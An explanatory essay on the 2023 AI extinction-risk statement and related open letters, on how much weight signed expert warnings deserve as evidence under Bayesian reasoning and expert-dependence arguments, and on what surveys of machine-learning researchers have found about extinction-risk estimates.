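# Expert concern and the 2023 extinction-risk statements as evidence for AI catastrophe

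## What the 2023 statements said and who signed them

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that future AI systems, or people using them, will kill every human being. The idea is decades old but reached mainstream politics only in 2023, when several hundred AI researchers, company heads and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that listed it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No AI system has killed people on the scale of either, so the public case for concern has relied heavily on the opinions of people who know the technology, expressed in signed statements and surveys. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher gives roughly a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some readers find those opinions alarming, while others ask why anyone's opinion about an event that nobody has seen should count for much.

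### The 2023 extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a 22-word statement on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter, because more people could agree to it.

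In a preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion". They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, which means that the experts who held it would also know that the others did. A researcher who worries in private but expects colleagues to laugh keeps quiet, and other researchers then underestimate how many people share the concern. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, told reporters for The New York Times' *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their fears only in private. He called it a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers". Vincent's *Tech world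 warns risk of extinction from AI* reports a blunter reason that he gave the Australian broadcaster ABC, which was that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

The organisers set out to show that many experts were concerned, not to measure what share of the field was. A list of signatures cannot provide that figure because it leaves out the people who read the statement and declined to sign.

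The names are genuine, as far as the organisers could check. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact". Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories at release. Over 100 of them were professors of AI.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, were at the top of the list. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI. The inference from these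 people's worry to a real danger may be flawed, but they knew the technology well.

The organisers sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group included the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, the musician Grimes, and several people who had spent their careers on the other dangers listed in the statement: Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official for nuclear, chemical and biological defence; and Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases. These specialists understand nuclear or biological threats to whole societies, but their professions give them no special insight into AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed too. When Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, asked whether this might draw attention away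 from climate change, McKibben replied that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped to see one such challenge met in time.

The most conspicuous absence was Yann LeCun, then at Meta, Facebook's parent company. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted, so anyone who defers to them because of that prize has the same reason to listen to him. No leader of Meta signed, although two of its employees appear on a later copy of the list. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and teacher, did not sign either. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), Ng wrote that he respected some of the scientists who had signed, and asked for a conversation about realistic risks instead.

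### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

People often confuse the 2023 extinction statement with two open letters from another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute. The institute released the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement and shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-4, then its most powerful language model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors would enforce. The letter also called for many other policies, including new regulators, tracking of large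 computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The concerns in the letter range from propaganda and job losses to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, an AI company. The institute's count has since reached 31,810.

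Bengio and Russell signed both 2023 documents. Musk and Wozniak signed the pause letter but were not among the signatories of the extinction statement at its release, while Altman, Hassabis and Hinton signed the statement but not the letter. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Hinton, as Meyer points out, was still employed by Google in March and was avoiding criticism of any company. The letter also asked the company heads to stop doing something, which the extinction statement did not. Meyer thought the statement's lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for them, a suspicion close to the charge that the warning was good marketing. The laboratories carried on training, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) describes the pause as a call Silicon Valley did not heed.

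The Future of Life Institute's second document, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, came out on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported doing so. Unlike the pause in the earlier letter, the ban has no fixed length. Russell, who also signed this statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

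Its supporters came from a far wider political range. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and former Donald Trump aide Steve Bannon alongside Hinton. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) added Bengio, Wozniak, evangelical leaders, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The announcement named no head of a leading AI company. The institute has counted more than 134,000 signatures.

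In a newsletter that autumn, the Center for AI Safety compared the three texts. It described its own statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame, and the 2025 superintelligence statement as a broad coalition's call for action. For anyone using signatures as evidence about extinction, the wording matters more than the number of people who signed. Someone could sign the pause letter because they worried about propaganda, or the superintelligence statement because they believed the public should have a say. Only the Center's statement has the word "extinction" in the text that people endorsed. In the 2025 document, the word appears in an introductory paragraph on context, outside the statement itself.

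### What a signature commits the signatory to

Even that sentence commits its signers to little. It gives no probability or date, and it does not specify how AI might cause extinction, what anyone should do about it, or who should do it. DW's reporters noticed most of these gaps on the day of release.

The organisers kept the extinction-risk statement short on purpose. Hendrycks told *Fortune* that a longer text can bury its core message and that "people might object to small details". The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reports that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, and quotes Hendrycks as not wanting to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". In Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* (2023), Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, called the signatories he knew reputable and solid scientists,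 but argued that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that they should have been more specific about what they feared.

Two people can both sign the sentence in good faith even if their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI this century differ by a factor of 500. One might put the chance at 0.1% and the other at 50%. With about eight billion people alive, the first estimate comes to eight million expected deaths (0.001 × 8 billion), a little more than governments have officially reported from Covid-19. Someone who thinks pandemics should be a global priority can reasonably conclude that AI should be one too. The second estimate comes to four billion expected deaths, and the person who holds it may find the sentence absurdly mild.

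Four of the people who signed gave very different estimates of the risk. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2%, and Bengio put it at about 20%. Hendrycks has said more than 80%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn of the danger, has said more than 95%. They do not all define catastrophe the same way, and some figures include outcomes short of extinction, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

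At least one signatory did not believe that AI posed an extinction risk. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was surprised by the headlines and published a clarification two days after the release. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction", he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as risks worth taking seriously without panic. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

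Schneier's reading is hard to reconcile with the statement's wording, since one cannot mitigate a risk that does not exist, and there is no sign that many others read it his way. But his case shows how little can safely be inferred from any single signature. The statement is about how high the risk should rank among the things governments work on, while much of the publicity was about how large the risk is. The organisers headed their press release with the words "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a different claim that nobody had signed. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) keeps closer to the text, describing it as a call to treat the issue as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war.

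### The concreteness objection

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also drew the strongest criticism. On the day of release, the philosopher Seth Lazar and two computer scientists replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023), arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They wrote that the world was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun, and they asked whether extinction from AI was "equally pressing". If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories instead expected the danger only after some scientific advance that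 nobody could yet foresee. In that case, the harms AI was already doing should come first, because people can study and reduce those now. Schneier, who had signed the statement, quoted this passage and agreed with it.

The concreteness objection can go further than Lazar and colleagues took it. Nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945. Physicists can calculate what a warhead does, and analysts can estimate how many there are. Influenza killed tens of millions of people from 1918 onwards, and epidemiologists can estimate from past outbreaks how often to expect another. Extinction from AI has no precedent, no rate of occurrence and no agreed chain of events leading to it. People can imagine any number of dangers, but money and political attention are limited, so governments need a test for which dangers to treat as top priorities. A sensible test is whether the danger has already happened,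 at least on a smaller scale. AI catastrophe fails it, and a list of eminent signatories does not change the result, because their signatures are evidence of what they expect, not of what anyone has observed.

The claim that the danger is a long way off was a guess about expert opinion in May 2023, and it is now out of date. By October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had introduced its statement by noting that many leading companies had the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade, and Hardin had reported that leading experts thought it was less than ten years away. The demand for a shutdown was also hasty. A company head who puts the risk at 1% and expects competitors to carry on can sign the sentence without contradiction, even if the reasoning may look self-serving to outsiders.

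People who rank nuclear war and pandemics as grave dangers are also extrapolating, since nobody has observed a nuclear war between two nuclear powers or a pandemic that ended the species. But they can extrapolate from smaller events of the same kind, whereas there has been no AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima or the 1918 influenza. Hendrycks replied in the press release that the world needs "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". That assumes AI researchers are in a similar position to know what is coming, which is in dispute. It therefore remains unclear what signed concern can add as evidence when nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

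## How an expert's warning counts as evidence

Philosophers call a statement testimony when others take it as a reason to believe what it says. Most of what anyone knows about the age of the Earth or the safe dose of a drug comes from testimony, so relying on other people's word does not in itself discredit a belief. Unlike most people who testify, AI researchers who warn of extinction are describing something that has not happened. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that a juror who did not see a crime can still check on a witness by finding out whether the witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented event that way, but a listener can still ask how much more likely this person was to give the warning if the danger is real than if it is not.

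### The arithmetic of a single warning

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns that question into a calculation. The simplest version uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the listener gave the claim before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the warning if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

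The numbers in this example are invented. A listener starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the risk from AI is serious, where "serious" might mean at least a 1% chance of extinction this century. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Then an expert warns about the risk. The listener thinks this expert had a 60% chance of warning if the risk is serious and a 30% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds double to about 0.86, a probability of about 46%.

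Now suppose that the expert would probably have warned either way, perhaps because she is a habitual pessimist or because the warning helps her employer. If the chance of a warning is 80% when the risk is serious and 70% when it is not, the ratio falls to 1.14 and the listener ends up at about 33%, hardly above the starting point. With these chances, the result is the same whether she sincerely believes the warning or is exaggerating.

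If a warning raises the listener's belief, the absence of one must lower it. The first expert's silence would lower it from 30% to about 20%. The habitual pessimist's silence would lower it to 22%, a bigger change than her warning could cause. The listener should therefore also count the prominent researchers who declined to sign the 2023 extinction statement, although a refusal is almost no evidence about AI if someone refuses because they dislike group letters.

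Every likelihood ratio in this debate is somebody's judgement, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to work out how often experts warn when the danger is real. People also start from different priors. A sceptic who begins at 1% should move to 2% after hearing the first expert's warning, and can agree completely with the other listener about how strong the warning was as evidence. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2010) argues similarly in *What should we do when we disagree?* that how far a person should move when others disagree depends on how well justified their confidence already was. The concreteness objection affects the prior. The lack of a precedent is a reason to start with a low one, and therefore to ask for more testimony before worrying, but not a reason to give testimony no weight.

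### What the second warning adds to the first

Hundreds of people signed the statement, but how much their agreement counts as evidence depends heavily on how they came to agree. If ten experts give fully independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 1,024. The listener who began at 30% should then be more than 99% sure, and the sceptic who began at 1% should be at 91%. If nine of the ten are only repeating the first, the combined ratio is 2, and the listener who began at 30% should be at 46%, the same as after one warning.

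Independence here does not mean that the experts' opinions are unrelated. Two good doctors usually agree, because both are responding to the same illness. What matters is whether the second expert's agreement depends on the truth or only on the first expert. Goldman shows this by splitting the likelihood ratio for two concurring experts into two factors:

P(first warns | serious) / P(first warns | not serious) × P(second warns | first warned, serious) / P(second warns | first warned, not serious)

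If the second expert is a guru's disciple who believes whatever the guru believes, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the factor equals 1 and changes nothing. Someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether or not the risk is serious. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each later expert has a 90% chance of joining the earlier ones if the risk is serious and a 75% chance if it is not. Each later warning then multiplies the odds by 1.2, and all ten warnings together multiply them by about 10. This raises the listener's estimate from 30% to about 82%, a large change, but the combined ratio is a hundredth of what a naive count would give.

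Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that depends on someone else's can ever count as further evidence. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the papers of three equally able classmates. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the opposite one. The majority favours Beth and Chad's answer, unless the student saw Chad copying from Beth. Lackey had objected in 2013 that the value of a copied answer depends on how it was copied. If Chad considered whether Beth was reliable, or looked over her working, his agreement is worth something even though he got the answer from her. The arithmetic supports Lackey. If Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, he agrees with her every time she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of her answer.

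Barnett accepts that a critical copier adds evidence but keeps the principle that a fully dependent opinion adds none. He tests for dependence by asking whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. In his other main example, millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one woman tells it from the movements of its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When the millions disagree with the woman, an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions were bound to agree with one another and so count as one opinion. Experts who have never met can be dependent in this way if they all rely on the same method or argument.

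### How far the AI signatories depended on one another

Nobody has measured this dependence for the 2023 extinction statement, but the indirect evidence of it is strongest for people who work on AI safety full time. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined that community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In the typical path they describe, a computer science student joins a campus group and reads books like *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how a machine smarter than humans might escape control. The student then finds the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models. If ten people who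 had followed that path signed a statement about extinction, an observer could have predicted most of the signatures from the path alone, so by Barnett's test the later signatures add little evidence.

The money also came from few sources. Ahmed and colleagues describe how grants from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, strengthened the community in 2022, before FTX went bankrupt. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and research, describes a "one-donor field" that became international and increasingly governmental as state money overtook philanthropy around 2023. A dominant donor can produce agreement without anyone being dishonest, simply by funding people who already share the donor's view of the problem. Goldman worried that research communities in general may also overstate their evidence to outsiders to attract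 funds. If everyone in a field does this, a second opinion from within the field will not reveal it.

Social ties matter because the weight of agreement among scientists depends on their readiness to criticise one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths in doing so. But the community does not blindly follow one leader, and some views within it have changed in response to argument. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the community's main meeting places, describes significant gaps in early arguments that AI would leap from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. It notes that a number of people became more sympathetic to the view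 that AI would advance more slowly once others had published the case for it.

If visible names encouraged people who had kept quiet to sign, as the organisers hoped, later signatures also depended on earlier ones. A researcher who had worried privately for years and signed only after seeing Hinton's name still provides separate evidence, because Hinton influenced the decision to sign but not the belief. A researcher who had no settled view and signed because Hinton had is closer to Chad copying from Beth, but the list doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of signature.

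The best evidence of separate routes to concern comes from the most famous signatories. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio described how he changed his mind. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about the danger of losing control over superhuman AI. He still thought AI research was on a good path, because he believed human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. He had spent over two years on a method for giving neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, and GPT-4 was visibly improving at this, apparently without any new design principle. He revised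 his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. The community's standard argument had not been enough to convince him, and his own technical knowledge was a large part of what did.

Hinton reasoned that digital computation is better suited to acquiring vast knowledge than the analog computation of a biological mind, and so will eventually prevail, according to Noema's summary of a lecture he gave at Oxford. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Both men had worked on neural networks for decades without giving this warning, so their warnings were much harder to predict than a career safety researcher's and should count for more.

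Hinton and Bengio knew each other's views, however. When Democracy Now! asked Bengio why he had signed, he said that "like Geoff, I changed my mind". In his essay, he credits a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 with explaining why machines that matched human intelligence would soon exceed it. They would do so because computers can pass knowledge to one another many orders of magnitude faster than people can by speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. But Bengio had already signed the pause letter in March, so that talk cannot have started his concern. More likely, their warnings are linked because the same products alarmed them both. If fluent chatbots make AI seem closer to human intelligence than it is, they could have misled both men at once. Their two warnings together are therefore stronger evidence than one alone, but weaker than two independent warnings would be.

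### Choosing between experts who disagree

The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award split two to one, with LeCun on the other side. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts conflict:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- the agreement of other experts
- the verdict of qualified third parties, including degrees and prizes
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right

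Their shared prize cannot settle the matter, and it rewards contributions to deep learning, which take a different skill from forecasting the technology's effects on the world. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Commercial interests may also distort warnings about AI, though the direction is less obvious.

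Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence, because a layperson can often check afterwards what only an expert could have known beforehand. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Nobody would be left to check a prediction of human extinction, so laypeople have to judge experts by their forecasts on nearer and smaller questions.

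Goldman concluded that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group whose members follow one another. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that people should treat experts as independent until they have evidence to the contrary, which would mean going by the number of experts on each side by default. Goldman disagreed because people who work in the same field very often share an influence, whether or not they influence one another directly. This seems right for AI, and it applies to the sceptics as much as to the signatories. Bengio recalls that arguments for setting the danger aside, which he used to accept, were common in the AI community, and a researcher can absorb those from colleagues as uncritically as arguments for concern.

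Some philosophers think that a layperson who has identified the better expert should adopt that expert's view without weighing it against other evidence. Joseph Raz argued that if an authority is right more often than I am, I will be wrong more often by overriding their judgement with my own than by deferring. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that it is better to follow the authority except when what they say is highly doubtful, and that nobody can do this without considering their other evidence. Raz's approach also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other. Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers, as jurors treat expert witnesses. An expert's word is then one piece of evidence, and the expert should be able to explain it.

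Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who has not seen a patient's test results. A competent colleague has told her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and she passes this on to the patient as her own expert judgement. The diagnosis is correct and she has good reason to believe it, but she cannot answer questions about it, and Lackey argues that she should not have asserted it flatly. A machine-learning professor who signed the 2023 extinction statement out of respect for Hinton or Bengio, without having studied the arguments, was in Matilda's position. Readers can identify signatories who were not in that position by looking for those who have explained their reasons elsewhere, as Bengio did.

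### When the reasons make rank redundant

Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse under a heavy lorry. If she gives no reasons, it matters a great deal whether she has thirty years' experience or is a first-year student. If she hands over her load calculation, and the listener can check every line of it and the measurements behind it, her experience hardly matters. People sometimes summarize this as "argument screens off authority."

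The reason lies in how an expert's opinion comes to be evidence in the first place. If a claim is true, there tend to be good reasons for it, and experts who come across those reasons tend to believe the claim. A listener who knows only what the expert believes is guessing that the reasons exist. Once the listener has the reasons in full, the guess is redundant:

P(serious | reasons, expert's opinion) = P(serious | reasons)

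A reader who is persuaded by Hinton's comparison of brains and computers, and then worries even more because someone as eminent as Hinton believes it, is counting the same evidence twice. Likewise, if a reader fully understands the argument and finds it weak, Hinton's reputation should not make it much more convincing.

In practice the equation holds only roughly, and for many listeners not at all. The reasons experts give in public are often a small part of what convinced them. Experts are also more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and some of their judgements rest on experience they cannot write down. Listeners tend to overrate how well they have understood a technical argument. Goldman separates the statements in an expert's case that an outsider can assess from those that only specialists can, and expects much of the case to be the second kind. He thinks outsiders who cannot follow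 the argument can still judge how the debate is going. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He adds that quick, polished replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

The case for extinction risk rests on both technical and non-technical claims. Most people need help with the technical questions, such as whether engineers can reliably give an AI system the goals they intend and whether present methods will keep producing more capable systems. But a historian or an economist may be better placed than a Turing Award winner to judge whether rival companies will cut corners on safety or whether governments would react in time. The extinction-risk statement contains no argument, so the signatories' names are the only evidence for someone who reads nothing else.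 The names should matter less as a reader studies the reasons for concern, except on technical points the reader cannot judge.

### "Probable" and "worth investigating"

A warning can support the conclusion that a danger is probable, or the much weaker conclusion that it deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes disagreement about what to believe from disagreement about what to do. Bengio illustrates the distinction with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who discussed in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and, with a scientist's caution about making claims, thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Szilard was cautious about the danger instead, and thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

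Another invented example shows how little evidence the weaker conclusion needs. A government is considering a $100 million research programme on a possible catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the catastrophe is coming, the programme has one chance in a hundred of leading to its prevention, so its expected benefit in that case is $10 billion. The programme therefore pays for itself if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. Suppose officials put the probability at 0.6%, then hear one credible warning with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises their estimate to about 1.2%. They should now fund the research, even though they should still think the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen.

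Critics can fairly complain that this reasoning justifies too much, because a large enough imagined loss would justify spending on any prediction, and extinction is about as large as a loss can be. Two things limit it. A warning from someone who would have given it anyway has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the probability, however terrible the predicted outcome. The research must also have a real chance of finding something out or preventing something, and that needs its own evidence. The concreteness objection's point about limited money still holds too, because a programme that is worth its cost may still be a worse use of $100 million than preparing for the next pandemic.

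The 2023 extinction statement calls for more than an investigation, so showing that the risk deserves study is not enough to establish it. Its supporters also need to show that useful measures exist and that these deserve to compete with measures against pandemics and nuclear war. They do not need to show that extinction is probable, so a critic who shows only that the signatures fail to establish a high probability has not answered the statement.

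## What surveys of AI researchers have measured

A survey can show how common concern is among AI researchers better than a list of signatures can, because its organizers choose whom to ask and can count those who are not worried. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the source of the widely quoted estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

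### Who answered and which questions they saw

For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one leading journal (JMLR). They found working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each $50, or an equal donation, to take part. In October 2023, 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question, so those who did not respond could in principle hold quite different views. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the peer-reviewed version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, under the same title in 2025.

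Only about 10% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so the survey reaches well beyond the close-knit AI safety community. Respondents also answered anonymously, so they had no reason to adjust their estimates to align themselves with Geoffrey Hinton or to avoid looking foolish. They may still have absorbed their views from the same colleagues and headlines.

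Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the team's choice of venues left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Many researchers there study harms that AI is already doing, and their answers might have lowered the risk estimates. The effect would probably have been small, because both conferences are far smaller than NeurIPS.

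Each respondent received a random selection of the questions and, on some topics, one of several wordings. This kept the survey short and also made it possible to test the effect of wording. Because the wordings were assigned at random, a consistent difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they were shown, and at least 95% of all respondents answered each of the two kinds of question that mentioned extinction. Some readers have misunderstood the design and wrongly concluded that most respondents skipped the questions about extinction.

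### The four extinction questions and their results

The first kind of question was about the overall effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

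Each person also saw one of three direct questions about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version was about future AI advances as the cause, another was about human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and the third was about future AI advances within the next 100 years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means.

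| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

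The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% on the overall-impact question to 51% on the question about control.

On the overall-impact question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Almost half of that group still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Newspaper stories about "worried researchers" tend to omit that most respondents expected advanced AI to do more good than harm.

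Experience made little difference to the answers. Among all respondents, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 56% of those whose work had been cited more than 10,000 times and 48% of those with 20 years or more in their field. On the direct questions, the median answer was 5% in both universities and industry. It was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe.

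### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. When a minority gives very high numbers, the mean rises above the median, because an answer can be far above a median of 5% but at most five points below it. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%, similar to the real results.

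The spread that Grace and colleagues report confirms that the real answers had this shape. On the direct question about AI advances, the 25th and 75th percentile answers were 19 percentage points apart. Since nobody can answer less than 0%, at least a quarter of respondents must have said 19% or more.

Which average to quote depends on its purpose. The median is better for describing what an ordinary AI researcher thinks. A minister who has no idea which researchers to believe has a reason to prefer the mean, because it is the probability of catastrophe you get by picking a respondent at random and adopting their estimate. But a few careless or extreme answers can raise the mean a lot. If a tenth of respondents say 90%, they add nine percentage points to it. Careless low answers matter far less. AI Impacts concedes that many people who entered 0% or 1% might have meant a tiny fraction of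 a percent, but correcting their answers would leave the median unchanged and barely move the mean.

The researchers' answers are spread over most of the range from 0% to 100%, so neither average represents a consensus. The median would be the same if everyone had said 5%, but then a reader could reasonably take the agreement as a sign that researchers shared a method for estimating the risk. Because the actual answers differ so much, most of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is.

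### How the answers have changed since 2016

Grace's team asked the overall-impact question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5% each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The team first asked the two direct questions without a time limit in 2022. The medians for those questions stayed at 5% and 10% in 2023, and the means hardly changed.

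This stability is some evidence that researchers were not simply repeating one another. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio went public with their fears, and the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement made headlines worldwide. If researchers had been taking their estimates from famous colleagues, those estimates should have risen. They stayed level or fell, even though the same respondents now expected human-level AI considerably sooner. The median was also already 5% seven years before the statement, so the statement cannot have created it.

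The answers could also be steady without reflecting real opinions. Someone with no real opinion who has to give a probability for something unlikely but not absurd may well choose 5%, and would do so again the following year. The survey results can't be used to distinguish this habit from a stable belief.

AI Impacts has since published the results of the 2024 round. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This summary gives no probability, so it does not show whether the median is still 5%.

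### What counts as "disempowerment"

Three of the four questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the overall-impact question gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. News reports often shortened the result to a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but none of the questions was only about extinction.

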